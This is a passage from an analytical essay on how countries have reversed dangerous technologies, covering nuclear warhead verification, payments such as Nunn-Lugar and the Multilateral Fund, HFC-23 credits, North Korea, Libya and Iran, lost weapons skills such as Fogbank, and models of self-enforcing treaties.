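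The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts to suit the dummy. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors. At the last moment, the inspector decides which set to use on the object and which to use on a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one picked at random from a missile on duty. A set prepared for a dummy would give the wrong totals on the real warhead.

These methods check only the warheads that a country presents, so it could pass every test and still have others. To rule that out, inspectors would have to go back to production records, and those of the large nuclear powers cover decades of work at many plants. In 1996, the US Department of Energy reported that the country had about 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied, out of roughly 111 tonnes that it had made or acquired. The department put this down mostly to measurement and accounting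 errors, but 2.8 tonnes is enough for several hundred bombs.

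## Who paid for these reversals, and did payment work?

Inspections can show whether a country has kept an agreement, but they don't give it a reason to enter one. An actor will join a rollback only if what it receives is worth at least as much to it as what it gives up. If others gain more than it loses, they can compensate it fully and still benefit.

Suppose country A has a weapon that is worth 100 to it, in some common unit. Removing the weapon would be worth 90 to country B and 60 to country C. One possible deal is:

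| | Effect of removing the weapon | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | +115 | +15 |
| B | +90 | −70 | +20 |
| C | +60 | −45 | +15 |

B would lose if it paid for the removal by itself, but B and C together gain 150, so any total payment between 100 and 150 can leave all three better off. C may still hope that B will pay more, and if both hold back, A keeps its weapon. A also has a reason to exaggerate what the weapon is worth. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* studies this problem in treaties where rich countries pay poorer ones to join. It arises there because a country usually knows its own costs better than the payers do.

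Time causes more serious trouble. A surrenders its weapon once, but a promise it receives in return, such as a promise not to attack, may have to hold for decades. A should accept only if

*M* + *pV* ≥ *C*

where *M* is what it receives at the handover, *V* is what the promise is worth if the others keep it, *p* is the chance that they will, and *C* is what the weapon is worth. If *M* is 55, *V* is 60 and *C* is 100, A should refuse unless it thinks the promise has at least a 75% chance of holding. Once A has disarmed, it has little left with which to make the others keep their word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Exchanging goods in small steps helps, because neither side then risks more than one step at a time, but nobody can deliver decades of peace during a two-year withdrawal of warheads.

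### Warheads for fuel

In 1991 the US Congress set aside $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, in a programme usually called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. According to *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), the United States at first refused to pay Ukraine anything until the Rada, Ukraine's parliament, had approved disarmament. In June 1993 the United States offered to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles.

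The Trilateral Statement of January 1994 promised Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid. It also said that within ten months Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine fuel rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in exchange. Russia's atomic energy ministry didn't have enough money to start making the rods, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The first 60 warheads left in March, and the fuel had begun to arrive by April, after Ukraine complained about the delay.

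Russia agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the tactical nuclear weapons it had already received. American negotiators thought Russia had little hope of collecting that debt. Russia kept the agreement secret because other former Soviet republics had also returned tactical weapons and might have asked for the same.

Matching deliveries of warheads with fuel and dismantling money worked. The exchanges took place within a few years, while each side still wanted something from the other. Pifer writes in *Ukraine, nuclear weapons and the trilateral statement 25 years later* that every signatory except Russia met its commitments. In 2014, Russia broke its open-ended promise in the Budapest Memorandum.

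The $60 million was an advance on a much larger deal. In February 1993 Russia had agreed to take 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads, dilute it and sell it to the United States as reactor fuel. At 25 kilograms a warhead, that is enough for 20,000 warheads. Mixing one kilogram of 90% HEU with 29.5 kilograms of uranium at 1.5% gives 30.5 kilograms at about 4.4%, which suits a power station but can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. By the time the last shipment arrived in December 2013, Russia had earned about $17 billion, and the fuel had supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity for two decades.

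American power companies bought the fuel, so the purchase had no net cost to taxpayers, according to the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, suggested at the signing that the Americans were taking advantage of his country's difficulties. But the sales continued for 20 years, probably because both sides gained from each delivery and could stop if the other cheated. The sales did not come close to disarming Russia. Mikhailov had said in 1993 that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, so more than half may have remained.

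### Uranium and plutonium in Kazakhstan

Early in 1994 Andy Weber, an American diplomat in Kazakhstan, learned that a metal plant in the city of Ust-Kamenogorsk held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from a Soviet submarine project. The uranium was about 90% U-235, and American officials believed that Iran and Iraq were searching the region for bomb material. In an operation called Project Sapphire, 31 Americans worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks to pack the uranium into 448 containers. Two military transport planes flew it to the United States that November, where it was taken to a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for dilution.

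The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) estimates that there was enough uranium for about 20 bombs. Kazakhstan reportedly received around $25 million in money and goods. The commitment problem hardly arose, since the uranium left all at once and the deal did not depend on anyone's later conduct. Togzhan Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's disarmament, attributes the operation's success to Kazakhstan's wish to join the NPT, its trust in the United States, Russia's lack of interest in the uranium, and Washington's willingness to try something new, and does not include money among the reasons.

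Securing the old test site at Semipalatinsk took much longer. Soviet scientists had left plutonium in tunnels under Degelen Mountain, and after 1991 local people broke into the tunnels to salvage copper cable and other metal. Nunn-Lugar funded nearly two decades of work there by Kazakh, Russian and American scientists (National Security Archive, 2015). They filled tunnels with concrete and finished the main work in 2012, at a cost of about $150 million. The work required Russian help as well as money, because only the Russians knew which tunnels contained plutonium. Russia left the Nunn-Lugar programme in 2013.

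Private donors can pay too. Between 2001 and 2005, the American charity NTI supported the removal of 2,900 kilograms of uranium fuel, enriched to as much as 26%, from a reactor site on the Caspian Sea, according to its *Eliminating Highly Enriched Uranium in Kazakhstan*.

### The extra cost of giving up CFCs

Under the Montreal Protocol, richer members pay "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries through the Multilateral Fund. An incremental cost is what a factory spends to comply beyond what it would have spent otherwise. The Ozone Secretariat's list of these costs includes converting existing plants and buying patents, but higher running costs count only for a transition period.

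A factory that makes 100,000 refrigerators a year might spend $800,000 on new equipment and an extra $2 per refrigerator on the new refrigerant. If the Fund covers one year of running costs, the incremental cost is $800,000 + $200,000 = $1 million. If the new equipment also saves $100,000 of electricity that year, the factory should receive $900,000. It makes no profit from the grant, so it has little reason to use more CFCs to get one.

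Recipients have a reason to overstate their costs, so the Fund pays only costs that have been agreed. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. Equal voting probably made developing countries more willing to trust the Fund.

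Governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by the end of 2025, and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The amount paid out is less than a tenth of what the United States spent on destroying its own chemical weapons. By June 2026 the Fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. It reports phasing out 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, a total that combines production and consumption and weights each substance by the damage it does to ozone. That works out to about $7,600 a tonne. The real figure is somewhat lower, since part of the money went to cutting HFCs, which don't damage ozone.

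In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million carried over. The 2024–2026 budget was $965 million, including about $526 million in new contributions, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*. The treaty's technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the new budget covers 41% to 57% of the estimate. Many delegates thought the new budget was too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

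The shortfall may not cause problems immediately. The Fund approved only $138 million of projects in 2025, according to the Multilateral Fund's *2025* (2025), and three years at that pace would use about $415 million. But developing countries have to phase out nearly all HCFCs by 2030, and most of them must make their first cut in HFCs in 2029. If the work speeds up as it should, the money could run short as those deadlines arrive.

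### Paying for pollution

A different scheme paid factories far more to destroy a pollutant than the work cost, and some responded by making more of it. The pollutant, HFC-23, is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to companies and governments in richer countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

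A plant typically made about 3 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. Destroying that waste earned 35,100 credits. At €10 each, they were worth €351,000, or about €3,500 per tonne of HCFC-22, which was more than the refrigerant sold for. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit. Factories could therefore profit by making HCFC-22 mainly to earn credits for destroying the HFC-23, even though HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer and was being phased out under the Montreal Protocol.

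The scheme's managers saw the danger and limited credits to older plants and to past levels of output. This reduced the problem, but a plant could still gain by producing up to its limit. A related Kyoto scheme had weaker safeguards in Russia. Carbon market researchers Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants had raised their output of waste gases to record levels once the extra gas could earn credits.

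The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013. The Kigali amendment of 2016 now requires factories to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, but air measurements still show higher emissions than governments report. The treaty's members asked for more analysis of the gap at their November 2026 meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund would have paid only the incremental cost of destroying the gas, which would have removed most of the reason to make extra.

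### North Korea and Libya

Under a 1994 deal, North Korea stopped running its plutonium reactor and let inspectors watch the site. In return, it would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. The oil often came late, and the builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, a year before the target date for finishing it. Two months later, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

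Each side had some grounds for saying that the other had cheated first. The United States had spent more than $400 million on a deal that collapsed, but the site had produced no new plutonium for eight years. North Korea also abandoned two larger reactors that could have made far more. However, it had kept its old reactor and its used fuel, so it could return to making plutonium within months. The payments bought a delay, which could have lasted longer only if both sides had continued to think the deal was worthwhile.

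In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to end the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American planes were carrying away nuclear equipment. His main reward was the end of Libya's isolation. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. But in 2011, when Gaddafi used force against an uprising, NATO aircraft bombed his troops. Rebels overthrew him and killed him that October.

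The published terms of the 2003 deal did not promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people, so it's hard to say that NATO broke it. Libya had also been years away from a bomb, so keeping its programme might not have saved him. Other rulers could still conclude that disarming was dangerous. In March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry described the Libyan deal as a trick to disarm a country before attacking it.

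Cases like Libya and Ukraine make later deals more expensive. In the example at the start of this section, country A would accept 52 at the handover if it thought the promise had an 80% chance of holding, but it would want 70 if it thought the chance was only 50%.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A payment probably caused a reversal if the actor refused to reverse course without it, asked for it, and agreed once it was offered. If the actor had already decided to reverse course, the payment can only have affected the speed and terms.

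Nobody paid South Africa to dismantle its bombs, although it hoped for trade and better relations. Its government no longer thought the bombs were useful, so there was little loss to compensate. Kazakhstan's president, Nazarbayev, promised in May 1992 to give up its weapons before he knew how much money the country could expect. He was still asking Senators Nunn and Lugar about the amount that November, and Lugar mentioned $100 million to $200 million for destroying missiles and silos.

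Payment mattered more in Ukraine. Robin Möser, a historian writing in the forum by Pifer and colleagues, thinks Ukraine was always going to disarm and that only how and when were in question. The Rada's votes fit this view. In February 1994, three weeks after the Trilateral Statement, the Rada voted 260 to 3 to drop its conditions for ratifying START, which had included compensation. But the statement also offered security assurances and a way out of isolation, so we can't tell from the votes how much of the change was due to money. Pifer credits money only with "easing solutions".

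Payment probably made the most difference to the Montreal Protocol, since India and China held out for the Multilateral Fund. But the treaty's trade restrictions also gave them a reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives both the shrinking market and the promised payments as reasons why India joined in 1992. The restrictions probably reduced the amount of money needed to persuade India to join.

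A government that accepts payment still has to control its own companies. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce compliance as well as participation, and the same was true of CFCs. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China closed them. But illegal production of CFC-11 began a few years later, and the government had to curb it through inspections and closures.

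## What remains when the hardware is gone?

The illegal producers of CFC-11 in eastern China could start work quickly because the chemists, equipment and raw materials were already available. Rebuilding a capability after a rollback is called reconstitution. One of the oldest arguments against nuclear disarmament is that reconstitution would remain possible even if governments dismantled every bomb, because the knowledge of how to build one would survive.

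### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, thought this was "largely wrong". In their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that the physics in textbooks will survive anything short of social catastrophe. But they argue that building a nuclear weapon also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people hold through practice and that documents do not fully record. Their example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If the people with the skill die before they train successors, it is lost, and anyone who wants it back has to go through something like the original process of invention.

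*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the pair's longer academic article, which begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the plutonium was ready. An early plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the government had decided to purify plutonium on the site, but many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be trivial.

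Later programmes also took longer than one would expect if instructions were enough. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but Soviet scientists needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took longer still, even though it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. It is unclear how much of the Soviet delay was due to missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Iraq is perhaps a better example. It was very successful at buying equipment and documents, but by 1991 it still had no bomb, and a shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons.

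MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer models could not replace their judgement, and the pair concluded that only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left. Designers have an interest in saying that they are hard to replace, but they may still be right.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi concede to their critics that rebuilding nuclear weapons is easier than inventing them, because everyone now knows that they work. The Soviet government funded only a modest research effort before Hiroshima, but made the bomb a top priority afterwards. Rebuilding is also easier because civilian nuclear power keeps many of the relevant skills alive, later programmes could buy machines that the first ones had to make, and libraries hold decades of publications. MacKenzie and Spinardi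 also could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

The remaining argument in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" is more modest than "uninvention", but still useful. The paper compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction. After a long enough break, perhaps two generations, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much time and effort that other countries would have a fair chance of noticing. The paper still treats control of nuclear material as essential, and argues that governments would also have to come to see their interests differently.

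### Fogbank

A country can lose such skills without disarming. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. American workers made it in the 1980s, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more in the 2000s to refurbish the W76s. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who found that the NNSA had kept few records and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, according to the GAO, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

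Lost skill was only part of the problem. The Arms Control Association points to an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety and weak oversight, all of which the auditors had criticised. On the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's reading of the same report, bad management was at least as much to blame as a lack of trained people. But better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos later reported that the original makers had not known about one of the conditions their process depended on, so they could not have recorded it.

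Fogbank therefore supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of how skill disappears, but it supports their critics on how hard skill is to recover. The skill of making Fogbank was lost in about 20 years. A rich government with working laboratories and samples of the old material then recovered it at a cost that was a very small share of its nuclear budget.

Nuclear testing may be a harder skill to recover because so many specialists have to work together. The United States stopped testing in 1992, but presidential policy required it to be able to resume within two to three years. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how that ability declined even though the laboratories kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. A 2021 study concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed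 and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. One retired Los Alamos official said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". If the United States could not keep one part of its programme ready while it still had thousands of warheads, a disarmed country would probably find it very difficult to keep a whole programme on standby.

### Paying scientists to stay at home

Skill fades only if people stop using it. After 1991, the worry was that Soviet weapons scientists, whose salaries had collapsed or come late, would keep using theirs abroad. In 1992 the United States, Russia, the European Union and Japan agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv, and American programmes tried to create commercial jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

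The best evidence on whether Western grants discouraged Russian scientists from working for rogue states is a survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that those with Western grants were less likely to. The survey measured what people said they would consider, and almost nobody who had sold secrets would have admitted it. Scientists who won grants may also have had better prospects at home even without them.

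Records of where people went are poor. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from the Soviet germ weapons organisation had emigrated to places including the United States and Europe. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons. A former director of one of the organisation's institutes wrote in his memoirs that in 1992 he had been desperate enough to offer his services to the Chinese embassy.

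Scientists could also pass on what they knew without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that the danger had shifted towards training foreigners at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The best-known allegation about an individual is that Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, helped Iran's nuclear programme. He denied this and said that his work at the institute had nothing to do with weapons (*Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists*, The Diplomat, 2011).

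The feared exodus of scientists does not seem to have happened, but the grants were only part of the reason. Many scientists also had families, pensions and a sense of duty to keep them in Russia, and the economy recovered after 1999. Russia left the Moscow centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

### The South African engineers

Nobody ran a programme on that scale for the people who had worked on South Africa's bombs, and outsiders worried less about suppliers than about scientists. In September 2004 police raided Tradefin, an engineering firm outside Johannesburg, and found 11 shipping containers holding the pipes, pumps and valves for a uranium enrichment plant. Libya had ordered the plant from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had used stolen designs to build his own country's enrichment plant and then began selling the technology.

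The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reconstructs the deal. Johan Meyer, who owned Tradefin, had worked in South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s. Gerhard Wisser ran a firm that had imported equipment for the same programme in breach of sanctions. At a dinner in Dubai in 1999, one of Khan's associates offered Wisser a $1 million commission to find someone who could build "certain pipe work systems", and Wisser found Meyer. The finished equipment weighed 200 tons, and a South African official valued it at about $33 million.

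Khan's drawings were so poor that Meyer complained, and Wisser lent him an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve them. So the network needed experienced people as well as designs. It also needed a supporting industrial economy. Tradefin was supposed to make the centrifuge rotors too, but it could not get the right steel in South Africa, and the network moved that work to Malaysia.

Wisser at first said he had thought the equipment was for purifying water. In September 2007 he pleaded guilty to charges involving both Libya and Pakistan, according to *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation* (Minty, 2007), South Africa's report to the IAEA's board. He received three years of correctional supervision and a suspended 18-year prison sentence. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against Meyer in return for his evidence. The supplies to Pakistan ran from 1986 to 1995, spanning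 the years when South Africa dismantled its bombs and opened itself to inspection.

### Iran

The Khan network also sold Iran its first centrifuge designs. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had carried out coordinated activities before the end of 2003 that were relevant to making one.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. By January 2016 it had reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. But most of the removed centrifuges went into storage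 in Iran under IAEA seal, and the agreement let Iranian engineers continue some research on better ones.

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran stayed within them for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019. In April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60% U-235, when the agreement had allowed 3.67%. Early in 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce one bomb's worth of HEU in about 12 days. Turning it into a usable weapon would have taken longer, probably many months. Iran had used up the one-year margin less than four years after it began exceeding the limits, and many of its new centrifuges were much better than the ones it had put into storage.

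Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The United States struck three enrichment and uranium-processing sites with bombs and cruise missiles on 22 June. A leaked early intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, and they still had not been able to check what remained there when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

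Any estimate of the surviving material in late 2026 has to start from the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that the IAEA estimated Iran had on the day Israel first attacked. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Bombing can bury such material or make it hard to reach, but nobody can tell from the bombing how much is left, and Iran may have moved some beforehand.

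Expertise is even harder to count. Assassins began killing Iranian nuclear scientists in 2010, but the enrichment programme kept growing. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said a few days after the 2025 strikes that Iran could be enriching again within months, because it still had the knowledge and the industry. In two decades of running centrifuges, Iran has trained far more people than Israel has killed. The killings may have done more damage to any work on weapon design, which relies on fewer people.

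### How long would it take to rebuild?

The time and cost of rebuilding measure a latent capability and also show how far a rollback went. Ritchie describes a 2011 study that put nuclear disarmament on such a scale. It runs from a country taking its bombs apart but keeping everything else, including the parts, to a country abandoning the means of production as well.

The answer depends on what exactly the actor wants to rebuild. In 2017 the US Department of Energy allowed 6 to 10 months to prepare a simple nuclear test, 24 to 36 months for one with full instruments, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. It also depends on which task takes longest. If a country can work on everything at once, the time to rebuild is

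*T* = max(*m*, *e*, *s*)

where *m* is the time needed to obtain the material, *e* the equipment and *s* the skills. Suppose these are four years, one year and two years. Rebuilding then takes four years, and it would still take four if enough experts retired to double the time needed for skills. But if the country had kept its material, *m* would be zero and the same retirements would lengthen the job from two years to four.

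Tacit knowledge matters most where the nuclear material remains, as in South Africa. Cirincione (2004) estimated in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* that the country still had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for six bombs of the kind it once built, all of it under inspection. Ukraine, by contrast, had plenty of engineers but no way to enrich uranium.

Apart from the American estimate for Iran, the times in this table are rough judgements.

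| Case | What the actor kept | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, mid-1990s | Uranium, engineers | A year or two for a first bomb, longer as engineers retired |
| Ukraine, late 1990s | Missile industry, uranium ore | Probably five years or more, at a cost it could not then afford |
| North Korea, 1994 freeze | Reactor, used fuel | Months to resume making plutonium |
| Iran, 2016 | Centrifuges, engineers | About a year for one bomb's worth of HEU |
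| Declared chemical weapons | Chemical industry | Years for a large stockpile, far less for a few grams |
| CFCs | Chemical plants, raw materials | Months |
| Leaded petrol | A factory making the additive for aircraft | Months |
| DDT | A working factory | None |

A long rebuilding time helps only if others notice the attempt and act on it before it succeeds, so *T* should be longer than the time for detection and response together. *T* was far too short for illegal CFC-11, which took months to start making and about five years to expose. That delay was tolerable because ozone loss is gradual, but it would not be tolerable with a bomb. *T* grows as skilled people retire and shrinks as general technology improves, which is also why AI models become cheaper to rebuild.

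The time and cost of reversing a rollback show only whether an actor could go back, and some of the rollbacks that are easiest to reverse have lasted well. Any large oil company could sell leaded petrol again within months, but few drivers would want a fuel that ruins their catalytic converters. Iran had a year's margin in 2016 and started to use it up after the United States removed Iran's main reason for keeping to the agreement.

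## Which conditions made reversal possible?

Eight conditions might explain why some rollbacks happened and lasted: a slow route back, an acceptable substitute, few producers, harm that people can see and trace to its source, low value to the holder, cheating that others can detect, compensation, and outside pressure. The table shows whether each condition was present (yes, partly or no) around the time of the main decisions. Its last two rows cover failures, namely the nine countries that have kept nuclear weapons and the five European countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026.

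| Case | Substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Low value | Detectable cheating | Compensation | Outside pressure | Slow route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Ukraine | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Declared chemical weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
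| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| DDT | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Asbestos | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Countries that kept nuclear weapons | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

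These are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably move many of them by one step. "Low value" means low value to the people who could block the removal. Asbestos gets a "no" because mining towns depend on it, although most users could switch. South Africa had no substitute for its bombs because it didn't need one after the peace in Angola. For Ukraine, the substitute was a set of security assurances, and for Kazakhstan it was an alliance with Russia.

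Asbestos is still widely used, even though it was clearly harmful and had a good substitute and few producers. This suggests that these conditions are not enough for reversal.

### Why members stay in a treaty

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in one. As Barrett argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, so that each member does better by staying than by leaving.

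A made-up example shows why this is difficult. Suppose that cutting a pollutant costs a country 10 and is worth 3 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 7. If four countries sign a treaty to cut together, each gains 12 and pays 10, for a profit of 2. If one of them left, the other three would each gain only 9 for the same cost, so they would stop cutting too, and the one that left would lose its profit. The four therefore stay in the treaty. A fifth country would gain 12 at no cost by staying out but only 5 by joining (15 minus the cost of 10), so the treaty stays at four members even though the world has nearly 200 countries.

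Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each outsider loses 0.1 for every member. Joining costs an outsider 7 overall, so it will join once there are more than 70 members. Inside Climate News describes a tipping point of this kind in the Montreal Protocol. If the members together also pay each newcomer 4, the tipping point falls from 70 members to 30. The 30 members can easily afford this, since each gains 3 from the newcomer's cuts.

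The example also shows why "few producers" is an imprecise condition. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but depending on the problem, the limit may be below three countries or may be 200 or more.

*Prisoners to me, me, me*, a Times Higher Education review of Barrett's book on environmental treaties, lists trade sanctions among the reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded, but they may be hard to copy in other treaties. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Treaty members also lose trade when they impose restrictions, so countries outside the treaty may doubt that members will do it.

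Swanson and Mason (2002) concluded in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* that the Montreal Protocol had made a difference. They compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation, to test a claim some economists have made that self-enforcing treaties have no real effect because countries only agree to what they would have done anyway.

### When inspection is too dangerous to accept

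Customs records and air samples can expose illegal CFCs without revealing anything that matters to national security. Weapons inspections are riskier. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals spend heavily on weapons, rather than agree on limits and inspect each other, because inspectors also learn other things. They might learn where a base is weak or who guards the ruler, and the inspecting country may use that information to attack.

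In a simplified version of their model, a country will keep to a deal if

[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)]*S* ≥ *qG* − *k*

*q* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit the country would lose if the deal collapsed, *G* is how much better off the country would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

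If *q* is 0.2, *S* is 20 and *k* is 2, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of detection when *G* is 70, and at least 75% when *G* is 90. Suppose that inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. The two countries can still agree on inspections with a 50% to 60% chance of detection when *G* is 70, but they can't agree when *G* is 90 because the required 75% is above the 60% limit.

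The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fit this model well. They limited large warships without needing inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

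The 1987 treaty that eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that well-designed inspections can help make reversal possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory, so the final treaty allowed more limited ones. At a missile factory, for example, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. The treaty worked for about three decades, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. The Oreshnik missile, which Russia has since sent to Belarus, has a range the treaty would have banned.

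Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is less convincing. They argue that Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces and away from his security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had already penetrated inspection teams. This explains well why he obstructed inspectors when he had no weapons left to hide. They also argue that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened, but Iraq's late cooperation did not prevent the invasion.

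### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

Inspections reveal more about some technologies than about others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish each one's military uses from its civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
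| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so governments need inspectors inside it. But inspectors there learn little about the country's other military forces. When West German officials discussed the NPT with the United States in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but raised no wider military concern.

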